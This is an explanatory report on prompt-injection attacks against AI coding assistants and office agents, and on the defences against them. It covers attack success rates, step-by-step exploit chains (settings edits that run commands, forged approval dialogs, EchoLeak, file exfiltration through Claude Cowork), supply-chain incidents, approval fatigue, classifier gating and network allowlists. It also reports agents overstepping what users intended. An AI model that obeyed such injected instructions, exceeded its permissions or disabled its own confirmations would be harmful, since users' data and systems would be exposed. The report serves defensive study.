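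Attacks succeeded less often in the commercial products. On the same Python project, the average success rate for GPT-5.4-mini fell from 84.7% in the research program to 61.3% in OpenAI's Codex, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code. Results varied widely between attacks. Both products always deleted their execution history when instructed to, but neither ever changed the file permissions or added the attacker's login key.

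Some of that resistance depended on wording. When Fu and colleagues replaced explicit commands with more general repair language, those last two attacks succeeded in 33% to 47% of trials. The attack that stole a fake API key planted for the test worked without rewording, in 86.7% of trials on Codex and 53.3% on Claude Code. Both products ran in their default configurations, which in this setup let the agent act without human approval.

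Another attack was designed to waste money. The error message contained an instruction to keep retrying until the hundredth attempt. Successful attacks used an average of about 12 million tokens, the pieces of text that AI providers bill for, compared with 6,000 for the normal task. The research program didn't limit the number of steps, so a product with a limit would stop earlier.

Fu and colleagues also added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. A general warning about unsafe error messages left the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94.7%. A strict list of forbidden actions cut it to 6.0%, but the agent then completed only 60.7% of comparable legitimate requests. With GPT-5.4-mini, the strict list left just 20.7% of legitimate requests completed. A list of forbidden commands blocks legitimate requests along with attacks because the same command can be a sensible repair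 or an attack, depending on who asked for it.

### Do these rates apply to current assistants?

The 84% and 94.8% figures are not reliable estimates of the chance that an attack on a current coding assistant will succeed. AIShellJack tested mid-2025 versions of Cursor and Copilot. Fu and colleagues published more than a year later, but they used a smaller GPT model and the same Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Huang and colleagues had tested in 2025. They don't claim that their rates would hold in real projects, which have different access controls and more complicated code.

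Newer models may refuse more of these attacks, but some attacks can still succeed. The Stack reported that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin, in tests of Copilot Chat, could reliably trick even Claude Sonnet 4, the model he found most resistant.

The comparisons within each study are probably more useful than the overall rates. With the same model, changing the editor, the wording or the location of the text moved the results by tens of percentage points. A company that wants to know its own exposure would have to test the model and editor it uses together, with its actual approval settings.

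### When the assistant can change its own settings

Some attacks on code editors gave the assistant powers that the user had never granted. In 2025, a flaw in Cursor let an injected instruction run a command by editing the connector settings. It has the number CVE-2025-54135 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, demonstrated it with Slack:

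1. The developer connects Cursor to Slack.
2. The attacker posts a message with hidden instructions in a public channel.
3. The developer asks Cursor to summarise their messages, and the assistant reads the attacker's.
4. The assistant suggests an "improvement" to the connector settings file, with an entry for a new server.
5. Cursor writes the suggestion to disk before the developer accepts it, then automatically runs the new entry's start command.

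In the demonstration, the command only created an empty file, but it could have been anything the developer had permission to run. It ran before the developer had a chance to reject the suggestion.

The assistant had permission to edit files in the project, which Cursor treated as safer than permission to run commands, but for this file the two were effectively the same. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Cursor required approval to edit an existing settings file of this kind but not to create one, so the attack worked if the project didn't already have one.

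Abu reported the flaw on July 7, 2025, and Cursor merged a patch the next day. He says version 1.3 fixed it, but NVD lists every version below 1.3.9 as vulnerable, so 1.3.9 is the safer cutoff when checking an old installation.

Cursor's protection for the same file later turned out to have another gap. According to Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory*, the check for sensitive file names was case-sensitive in versions up to 1.6.23. On many computers, names that differ only in capitals refer to the same file, so an injected instruction could get past the check by changing a letter's case. Version 1.7 fixed this. Check Point Research also found that once a user had approved a connector, Cursor still treated it as approved after somebody changed its command.

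Copilot in VS Code had a similar weakness. Rehberger found that it could write to project files, including the project's settings, without approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how he used instructions in a source file to make Copilot turn on an experimental setting that disabled all confirmations, which let it run terminal commands. He reported the flaw on June 29, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August.

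Rehberger also pointed out that developers often use several assistants in one project, and that each keeps its settings there. One assistant could therefore loosen the restrictions on another by changing its settings. An editor that protects only its own settings from its own assistant would not prevent this.

Some attacks through project files may not involve the model. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in Claude Code in which a poisoned configuration file ran code before the user saw a dialog asking whether to trust the project. A model that better resisted prompt injection presumably wouldn't have helped, because the code ran before the user had given the assistant any work.

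### Attacks outside research

GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, listed no known exploitation of the Cursor flaw Abu found. But the entry dates from its publication on August 5, 2025, so it is little evidence of what happened later. Two other incidents that summer were real attacks involving AI coding tools, but neither began with an assistant reading a poisoned document.

The first was an attack on Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, through its VS Code extension. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, reported that the attacker used an access token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and that a release automatically included it. The attacker made the change on July 13, 2025, and Amazon published it four days later, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025). The extension had nearly a million installs. Amazon released a clean version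 on July 24.

JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added code called Amazon Q's command-line tool with a prompt to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. AWS found that the code failed to run because of a syntax error, so it made no changes to customers' systems.

The second attack, on August 26, was more successful. It targeted Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software that is downloaded 4.6 million times a week. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) describes how the attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflow to steal a token for publishing its packages. They then published malicious versions, which stayed online for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025).

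*Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that the malware tried to steal login keys, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets and upload them to public GitHub repositories. Snyk, a security company, found that it also prompted the victims' own AI command-line tools (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) to make an inventory of sensitive files.

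Both attacks were ordinary supply-chain compromises, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. They depended on tokens the attackers should not have had, one for changing Amazon's repository and one for publishing Nx packages. The prompts came from malicious code, not from a document the assistant was reading for the user, so even an assistant that perfectly separated documents from commands would have received them as if the user had typed them. The assistant could have refused because the request was dangerous, but the Nx malware was already running with the developer's permissions and could have searched for the files itself.

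People have also put prompt injection in agent skills that real users can download. A Snyk scan of 3,984 skills from public registries, cited in a 2026 article by Liu and colleagues, found critical security issues in 13.4% of them. Not all of those issues were deliberate attacks, but 91% of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious combined prompt injection with conventional malware. The scan didn't measure how many people installed the skills or lost data.

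## Do approval prompts protect the user?

An approval prompt lets the user check an action against what they meant to ask for, which is information the software doesn't have. In the shared project plan example, the access controls allowed every step of the leak. But Ann knows she wanted the comments dealt with and didn't want to give an outside contractor a list of security holes. If the editor shows her a prompt before it adds the list, she can stop it. She can also approve an exception that a strict rule would block.

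An approval prompt protects the user only if it appears before the action, describes the action accurately and covers what runs, and the user reads it. Researchers have found cases where each of these conditions fails.

### What a prompt has to show

To judge an outbound request, Ann needs to know what data would be sent, where it would go, whose access the assistant is using and what prompted the request. A good prompt might show her that the assistant is about to add 14 open security issues to a plan that an outside contractor can read, that it got the issues from the tracker through her account, and that it is responding to the contractor's comment.

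Ordinary software can supply most of the information in an approval prompt without relying on the model. The request contains the destination and the data, and the software itself attached the access token. The reason for the request is much harder to supply, because the software has a record of everything in the context but can't tell which passage led the model to act. The model could generate an explanation, but the attacker's text can influence that too.

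Canvas's first warning about Python provided none of this. The dialog Willison saw contained a general warning about network requests and a prompt to review the code. It would have used the same words for a program that charted public statistics and for one that sent the redundancy figures to a supplier. A programmer could have found the destination by reading the code, but many people ask ChatGPT to write code because they aren't programmers.

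The later confirmation for web previews was more useful because it appeared only when a preview tried to contact a third party that OpenAI didn't know. But OpenAI says that confirming lets the preview communicate with that third party, which is broader than approving a single message. The finance manager in the earlier example knows her supplier and wants the chart, so she would probably agree. OpenAI's description doesn't mention showing her the data, and without seeing it she would have no reason to suspect that the image's address contained the redundancy figures.

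### Prompts that appear too late

In December 2025, PromptArmor found that Notion AI asked for permission after it had acted. The researchers hid instructions in a job applicant's CV and asked Notion AI to update a hiring tracker from it. The assistant collected the tracker's text, put it in the address of an image on the researchers' server, and inserted the image into the page. Notion then asked whether the user trusted the outside site.

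This dialog showed the full address, so a careful user could have seen the destination and the data. But Notion had already saved the edit and the browser had requested the image, so the server's log contained salary expectations and comments on candidates whichever button the user clicked.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on December 24 through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The report was closed five days later as "Not Applicable". PromptArmor published its findings on January 7, 2026, and Notion told the firm that day that HackerOne's staff had assessed the report before it reached Notion. Notion deployed a fix for document edits that night. PromptArmor had also found that the drafting assistant in Notion Mail could load such images in an email draft, but its timeline doesn't include a separate fix for that.

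Some code editors had the same problem. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, reports that Windsurf wrote changes to disk before showing its "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, and that Amazon Q wrote them and then offered an "Undo" button. In Wiz's test, the change added an attacker's key to the file that controls who can log in to the computer, so the attacker could have logged in before the user responded. Amazon fixed this in May. Windsurf's developer had acknowledged the report but had not announced a fix when Wiz published.

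### Prompts that hide the action

Even when a prompt appears in time, the user may be unable to judge it. Few users can read an encoded web address, and a short command can be just as hard to assess. A user who lets an assistant run a project's setup script is approving everything in the script, which the prompt usually doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that uninformative prompts had contributed to 31 of them.

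An attacker can also make the prompt misleading. Checkmarx, a security company, demonstrated this on Claude Code and called it "Lies-in-the-Loop", according to Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools* (2025). Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* describes how it worked:

1. The attacker posts an issue on a public GitHub project, with instructions for AI assistants in it.
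2. A developer asks Claude Code to fix the issue, and the assistant reads the instructions.
3. The assistant prepares a command that includes the attacker's code, followed by a very long passage of harmless text.
4. The permission prompt displays all of this, but the long text pushes the dangerous part off the top of the terminal window.
5. The developer sees what looks like a sensible security fix and presses Enter.

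The command in the demonstration only opened a calculator. Every developer who tried the test approved it, though Checkmarx doesn't say how many there were. A developer who scrolled up could have found the command, but Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* explains that an attacker can put harmless text before the command as well. The researchers also managed to alter the one-line summary that Claude Code shows with a command, which is the closest thing in the dialog to a reason for running it.

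Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model, because the user still had to approve the command and was responsible for reading the whole prompt. Checkmarx called the position consistent but thought it would be little comfort to a victim. It recommended limiting prompt length and writing the summary only after the command is final. Both changes would help, but a summary written by a model could still be wrong.

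In Wiz's attack, approval prompts showed users the wrong file name. A malicious project contained a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file) with the name of an ordinary settings file. When the user asked the assistant to set up the project, it followed the link and changed a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. Cursor and Google's Antigravity showed only the link's harmless name. In Claude Code, the model identified the real file in its reasoning, but the prompt still showed only the link's name.

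Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw. Anthropic at first rejected the report because the user had chosen to trust the project folder and had approved the edit. In July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a warning about such links in version 2.1.32, released nine days before the report. That is hard to reconcile with Wiz's results, which list the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onward show the real file and warn the user.

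### Approvals that outlast what the user approved

Cursor showed an approval prompt the first time a project used a connector, but it tied the approval only to the connector's name. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that someone who could edit a shared project could add a connector with a harmless start command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor then ran the new command without another prompt every time the colleague opened the project.

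According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the flaw affected Cursor versions up to 1.2.4. Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29, 2025, without mentioning the flaw in its release notes. Charikov and colleagues tested that version and found that any change to a connector's settings, even an added space, now triggered a new prompt.

This closes the gap they found, but a team that often adjusts its connectors will see more prompts. It also covers only the settings, so if somebody changes the program but not the command that starts it, Cursor won't detect the change.

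An approved command can do more than the user expects even when no attacker is involved. In *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), Claude Code ran an approved command to save changes in a project set up to include every modified file automatically. In 9 of 20 runs, the command also saved a file that the approval wasn't meant to cover. The study is a working draft on one product, in a project built to cause the problem.

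### How carefully do people read prompts?

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, so they seem to read some dialogs. But they can reject a plan because they dislike the approach, which doesn't show that they would notice an attack.

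Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

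The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about damage. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the study while preparing to replace these prompts with an automated system, so it had an interest in the result. The 13.6% figure may therefore not apply to developers on their own computers, but the decline over a session fits what researchers have found with other security warnings.

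Developers' own accounts also suggest that many prompts get little attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The most common kind was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%, and the least common was reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%. This order is worrying because the network request is usually the last chance to stop data theft.

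Developers who reviewed code carefully didn't seem much more careful about approvals. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among those who didn't. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Their sample wasn't representative, and people may misremember how carefully they read.

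Many users avoid the prompts. In Anthropic's data, 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the software not to ask again about terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Asking less often

Running the assistant in a sandbox can reduce the number of prompts, because the assistant doesn't need to ask permission when it can't reach anything important. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing had cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. It describes the approach as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation. Checkmarx thought a sandbox might be the best defence against forged dialogs but doubted that a coding assistant could be confined properly and stay useful.

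Another approach is to ask for approval only before risky actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But it is hard to decide in advance which actions are risky. The attack on Cursor's connector settings, for example, began with what looked like an ordinary file edit.

Users may not be good at setting these rules themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some had a model review actions, and some wrote rules about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running.

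Prompts could also describe what a command will do, which might make the remaining decisions easier. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a system that first runs the command in a sandbox and reports its effects to an automated approver. In one case, the user had asked for a database update that would also have deleted three tables. Claude Code's automated check allowed it, but the effects report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. The typical report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record, and approval took about three seconds with or without the report. For outbound requests, the trial run would have to block network access, or it would send the data before the request was approved.

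### Letting a classifier decide

Claude Code now leaves most approvals to software. In auto mode, reading files and editing files inside the project usually go ahead without a check. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, decides on most others, such as terminal commands and web requests. When it blocks an action, the assistant looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

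Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. The software removes the assistant's explanations and everything its tools returned, so text in a hostile GitHub issue can't reach the classifier directly, and neither can a reassuring summary that the issue caused the assistant to write. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website for "validation", the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent anywhere.

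Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

The error rates depend heavily on the test:

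| Test of the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% missed |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% missed |

The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. A person can make the same mistake, but users at least know what they meant by their own requests.

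*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left it unclear what the user had permitted. It found a much higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported, partly because auto mode didn't check file edits. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the rate reached 81%, and 36.8% of the actions never reached the classifier. The tasks were chosen to be hard, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, but it means that auto mode protects the user much less when a request is vague.

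In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the commands that the testers saw. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. Having the testers review every command as well as the classifier would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. An attentive expert would probably add more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

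Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Also, a model graded the harm.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks off, so the test is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode added. The results are more informative for OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar automated reviewer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on, so the reviewer stopped about two-thirds of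 the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer after the test, so the current figure may differ.

### Undoing an action instead of approving it

Some actions don't need a prompt because the user can reverse them. Canvas's version history let users undo changes to documents, and auto mode skips its check on most project edits partly because developers can review them through version control. For a badly rewritten paragraph, this is better than a prompt because the user can judge the result instead of a description of it, but they still have to notice the problem.

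Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, recommend that permission systems make clearer whether an action is reversible. That depends on what else the action sets off. Deleting an image from a Notion page restores the page, but if the browser has already requested the image, the attacker keeps the hiring data. An editor can therefore rely on undo for changes to text, but it needs to hold back any image, link or settings change that could trigger a request until the user approves it.

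## How much do network restrictions prevent?

A network restriction can stop a leak after other safeguards have failed. Suppose the finance manager's assistant follows the supplier's hidden instruction, and she approves the chart without reading the image's address. If the editor blocks requests to the supplier's server, the supplier still doesn't receive the redundancy figures. Willison argues in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that cutting off communication is generally the easiest way to break up the lethal trifecta.

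Network restrictions rely on rules about which requests to allow, and researchers have repeatedly leaked data through allowed requests. They sent files to Anthropic's servers, passed data through a Microsoft domain, and spelled out a person's name by making an assistant choose which permitted page to open next.

### From no network to open access

| Restriction | What the assistant or its code can contact | How data can still leave | What the user loses |
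|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing outside the sandbox | Connectors and overlooked services such as DNS | New packages and live data |
| Cached pages only | Copies of pages that the provider has stored | Other tools | Recent or obscure pages |
| Allowlisted domains | Approved servers | An approved server that accepts an attacker's data | Every other site |
| Known addresses | Exact addresses from the user, a search or a public index | The choice of which address to open | Addresses the assistant composes |
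| Open access with monitoring | Almost any server | Almost any request | Little, but somebody has to watch |

With the network off, code can use only the files and packages already in its sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, this eliminates the risk that code sends data to outside servers, but connectors can still communicate whatever the network setting. An assistant with an email connector could therefore still email the data to someone. The block also has to cover supporting services such as domain lookups, which Check Point Research used to leak data from ChatGPT's container.

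An assistant limited to cached pages reads copies that the provider stored earlier. Its request goes to the provider's store instead of the website, so a URL containing private data never appears in the attacker's logs. The attacker can still put instructions on a page and wait for the provider to store a copy.

Allowlists for coding tools often start with the servers that distribute packages. When OpenAI gave the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, internet access in June 2025, it offered a ready-made list of 71 domains. Willison warned that any of them might turn out to allow exfiltration. OpenAI also let developers block POST requests and permit only request types that normally just retrieve information. This stops most file uploads, but the 50,000-character document from the earlier example would still fit into about 34 web addresses.

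For ChatGPT's own browsing, OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites wasn't enough. Many legitimate sites can redirect visitors to another address, so a link can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. A strict list would also cause frequent warnings, which people would learn to click through. ChatGPT therefore checks whether OpenAI's crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, has already found the exact address on the public web. If it hasn't, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user.

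With open access, Claude's code can reach any domain that isn't on Anthropic's legal blocklist. Anthropic advises users to watch what Claude does and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly. Willison thought similar advice for another Anthropic product was unfair because it expected people who aren't programmers to recognise signs of prompt injection. Even an expert would struggle to stop a single request in time.

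### How a browser preview enforces a limit

An editor can restrict a browser preview with a content security policy (CSP), a list of permitted sources that accompanies the page. Its entries include "img-src" for images, "connect-src" for most requests from scripts, and "default-src" for many of the kinds of request that have no entry of their own. The browser checks each destination against the relevant entry before it sends the request. CORS, by contrast, mainly controls whether a script can read the response.

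Suppose the finance manager's editor allows images only from its own domain. When the assistant's code requests a chart from the supplier's server, the browser finds no match under "img-src" and blocks the request before it leaves her computer. Code in the page can't loosen the policy, because if it adds a second one, the browser enforces both.

The policy has to cover every kind of request. If it restricted scripts but not images, the chart would still load and leak the figures. Form submissions need their own entry because "default-src" doesn't cover them. The editor also has to stop the preview from navigating to a new page whose address contains the data.

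A strict policy will block some requests that the user wants. Willison (2026) tested a way to make exceptions. When the browser blocks a request from a preview, code in the preview sends the error to the main page. The main page shows a prompt to add the domain to the allowlist, then reloads the preview. The browser blocks the request before the prompt appears, so this avoids the flaw in Notion's dialog, which appeared after the data had been sent. But the user approves a whole domain, so the browser allows later requests to it regardless of what they contain.

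### How a proxy restricts a server sandbox

Code on a provider's servers usually runs outside a browser, where a CSP has no effect. A provider can use a proxy instead, a program that relays network traffic and can refuse to pass it on. Infrashift's *Egress Filtering for AI Agents* describes a setup for containers that works roughly like this:

1. Settings in the container direct programs to send their web requests to the proxy.
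2. Firewall rules block connections that try to go around it.
3. The proxy compares the requested domain with the allowlist.
4. It relays permitted requests and returns an error page for the others.

The firewall rules are necessary because an attacker's code can ignore the settings in the first step. Installing those rules requires special privileges, so the provider must also prevent the assistant's code from using the same privileges to remove them.

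Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read the domain but not the rest of the address, the data or the account that will receive it. It can therefore restrict traffic to GitHub, but not to the company's own GitHub account. Infrashift's example list for installing packages includes GitHub, where the Nx malware uploaded its victims' credentials. A proxy has to decrypt the traffic to check more than the domain. This takes more work to set up and exposes any passwords in the traffic to the proxy.

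Users may be able to change the list of allowed domains. In a Claude product with tools for searching scientific literature, the proxy runs on each member's computer, and by default members can add domains. They don't have to call the IT department whenever a download fails, but an administrator can't assume everyone has the same restrictions.

### Current defaults

| Product | Default network access | As of |
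|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT canvas, enterprise workspaces | Code can run, but its network access is off | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT canvas, previews with network access | ChatGPT asks before a preview contacts a third party OpenAI doesn't know | June 2026 |
| Claude Artifacts | No outbound HTTP requests | December 2024 |
| Claude code execution, Free, Pro and Max | On, for packages from approved sources | May 2026 |
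| Claude code execution, Team | Either off or package managers only | May 2026 |
| Claude code execution, Enterprise | Off | May 2026 |
| Codex in the cloud | Off | June 2025 |
| Claude Code in the cloud | An allowlist of domains | July 2026 |
| Google Antigravity, browser tool | An allowlist of domains | November 2025 |

The canvas entries come from OpenAI, and the entries for code execution and Claude Code come from Anthropic, including its documentation for cloud environments. Willison reported the other three. Anthropic's help page gives both defaults for Team plans, so owners should check their own settings. The Codex entry is old but probably still correct, since OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that developers "can grant" Codex network access.

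A default that blocks network access for code doesn't necessarily apply to the assistant's other tools. Chico State's *Overview of ChatGPT Edu Workspace Settings* lists the Californian university's settings as of May 2026. Canvas code could run but couldn't access the network, while web search and deep research were both on. The ShadowLeak attack, which OpenAI has since patched, sent data out through deep research, so blocking network access for canvas code would not have stopped it. Similarly, switching off web search didn't stop Rovo from opening pages.

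Companies that use several assistants have to find all the relevant settings. PromptArmor lists separate controls for Claude's chat and for the local and cloud versions of both Claude Code and Codex.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is a single setting that restricts many of ChatGPT's outbound routes. OpenAI introduced it on February 13, 2026, for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, and began extending it to personal and self-serve Business accounts on June 4. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says it is meant for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives at prominent organisations. OpenAI doesn't think most people need it.

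The restrictions are deterministic, which means that ordinary software applies them whatever the model produces. OpenAI lists these changes:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep research | Off |
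| Agent mode | Off |
| Canvas code | Users can't approve network access |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, but it can use files that the user uploads |
| Apps on personal and self-serve Business accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Administrators choose which apps and actions remain |

The canvas restriction in Lockdown Mode stops users from approving connections. The finance manager can't approve the connection to her supplier, so the chart doesn't load and the figures don't leak.

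OpenAI lets administrators control apps in managed workspaces because some organisations depend on those apps, and it ranks app actions by risk. The high-risk group contains reads and writes through untrusted apps, as well as writes in trusted apps if an outsider might see the result. The medium-risk group contains searches of an administrator-managed index, reads from trusted apps, and writes that only trusted people can see. OpenAI considers those writes riskier than the reads. There is no low-risk group because even a read from a trusted app can supply private data that another action then leaks.

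In the example of the shared project plan, Ann's connection to the issue tracker is a medium risk if the assistant can only read from it. Letting the assistant write to the plan is a high risk because the contractor can see the plan. An administrator who followed OpenAI's advice would block the assistant from writing to the plan, which would prevent the leak. Ann would then have to edit the plan herself, including the parts unrelated to the tracker.

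ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, so an organisation has to restrict Codex separately. This doesn't matter for an executive who never writes code, but a developer could have strict limits in ChatGPT while Codex contacts outside servers from a project containing credentials.

Users with personal or self-serve Business accounts can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This helps when a cached search finds nothing useful, but it removes the protection from a chat that may already contain a file with injected instructions. In managed workspaces, the restrictions apply even if another of the member's roles permits a blocked feature. An owner has to remove the member from the Lockdown Mode role to restore the feature.

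OpenAI states that injected instructions can still affect ChatGPT's answers in Lockdown Mode, for example through a cached page or an uploaded file. The supplier's hidden passage could still lower the delivery costs in the report, and a worm like the one in Word needs no outbound request. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents all data leaks, and warns that enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques may still let data out.

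### EchoLeak and permitted domains

Microsoft 365 Copilot already had an injection detector, a link filter and a CSP when the security researchers at Aim Labs got past all of them. They reported the flaw, EchoLeak, in January 2025. Willison explains how the attack worked:

1. The attacker sent the victim an email with instructions that seemed to be for the human recipient. It never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's detector missed it.
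2. The email covered several topics an employee might ask about, such as taking leave, to make Copilot more likely to retrieve it.
3. When the victim asked about one of those topics, Copilot followed the instructions and put private data into the address of an image.
4. Copilot's filter removed ordinary links to images on outside sites but missed a less common way of writing them.
5. The CSP allowed images from Microsoft Teams domains. One of those domains had an address that would pass a request on to any server named in it, so the attacker used it to receive the data.

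The content security policy (CSP) allowed the image to load because its address was on a domain Microsoft had permitted. The victim didn't have to click anything. Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June 2025.

Other companies' lists contained simpler mistakes. Noma Security found that Salesforce's CSP for its AI agent still permitted a domain that had expired. The researchers registered the domain and, in a demonstration, used it to receive data about sales leads. By the time the flaw became public in September 2025, Salesforce had corrected the policy and added a check on the links its agent generates. The allowlist for Google's code editor Antigravity included Webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests it receives.

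Superhuman, an email application, allowed images to load from the domain that hosts Google Docs. The same domain hosts Google Forms, and a form can save data included in a web address. An email containing a prompt injection made Superhuman's assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form. The policy might have looked reasonable to anyone who thought the domain hosted only documents. Superhuman treated the report of the vulnerability as a serious incident and fixed it.

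Even the user's own inbox can be a risky destination. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. The emails could include images from outside servers, so data leaked when the user opened such an email. An attacker could also obtain OneDrive download links that worked without a login and use them to fetch whole files.

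### Claude Cowork and the attacker's account

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent for office work that can use files in a folder on the user's computer. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and blocks requests to nearly all outside domains. Two days after Anthropic released a preview in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described how to steal files through a domain that Cowork allowed.

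The user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a Word file that was presented as a skill for analysing them but contained an instruction in tiny white text. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the folder, Cowork ran a command that uploaded the largest file to Anthropic's Files API, a service that lets software store files for Claude to use. The request included the attacker's API key, so the file, which contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers, arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

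No approval prompt appeared. The network restriction let the request through because Anthropic's API was on the allowlist.

The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, PromptArmor got Opus 4.5 to leak customer records through the same API. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* describes Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's most capable model at the time. A stronger model might have refused more often, but the allowlist gave no protection once the model complied.

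Rehberger had already found the problem in Claude's ordinary chat. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, published in October 2025, explains that he looked through the domains permitted under the default setting, "Package managers only", and stopped at the first, Anthropic's API. An attacker could upload 30 MB at a time, enough for about 600 copies of the 50,000-character document (30,000,000 / 50,000). Unlike with the web-address route, the attacker doesn't need to encode or split anything.

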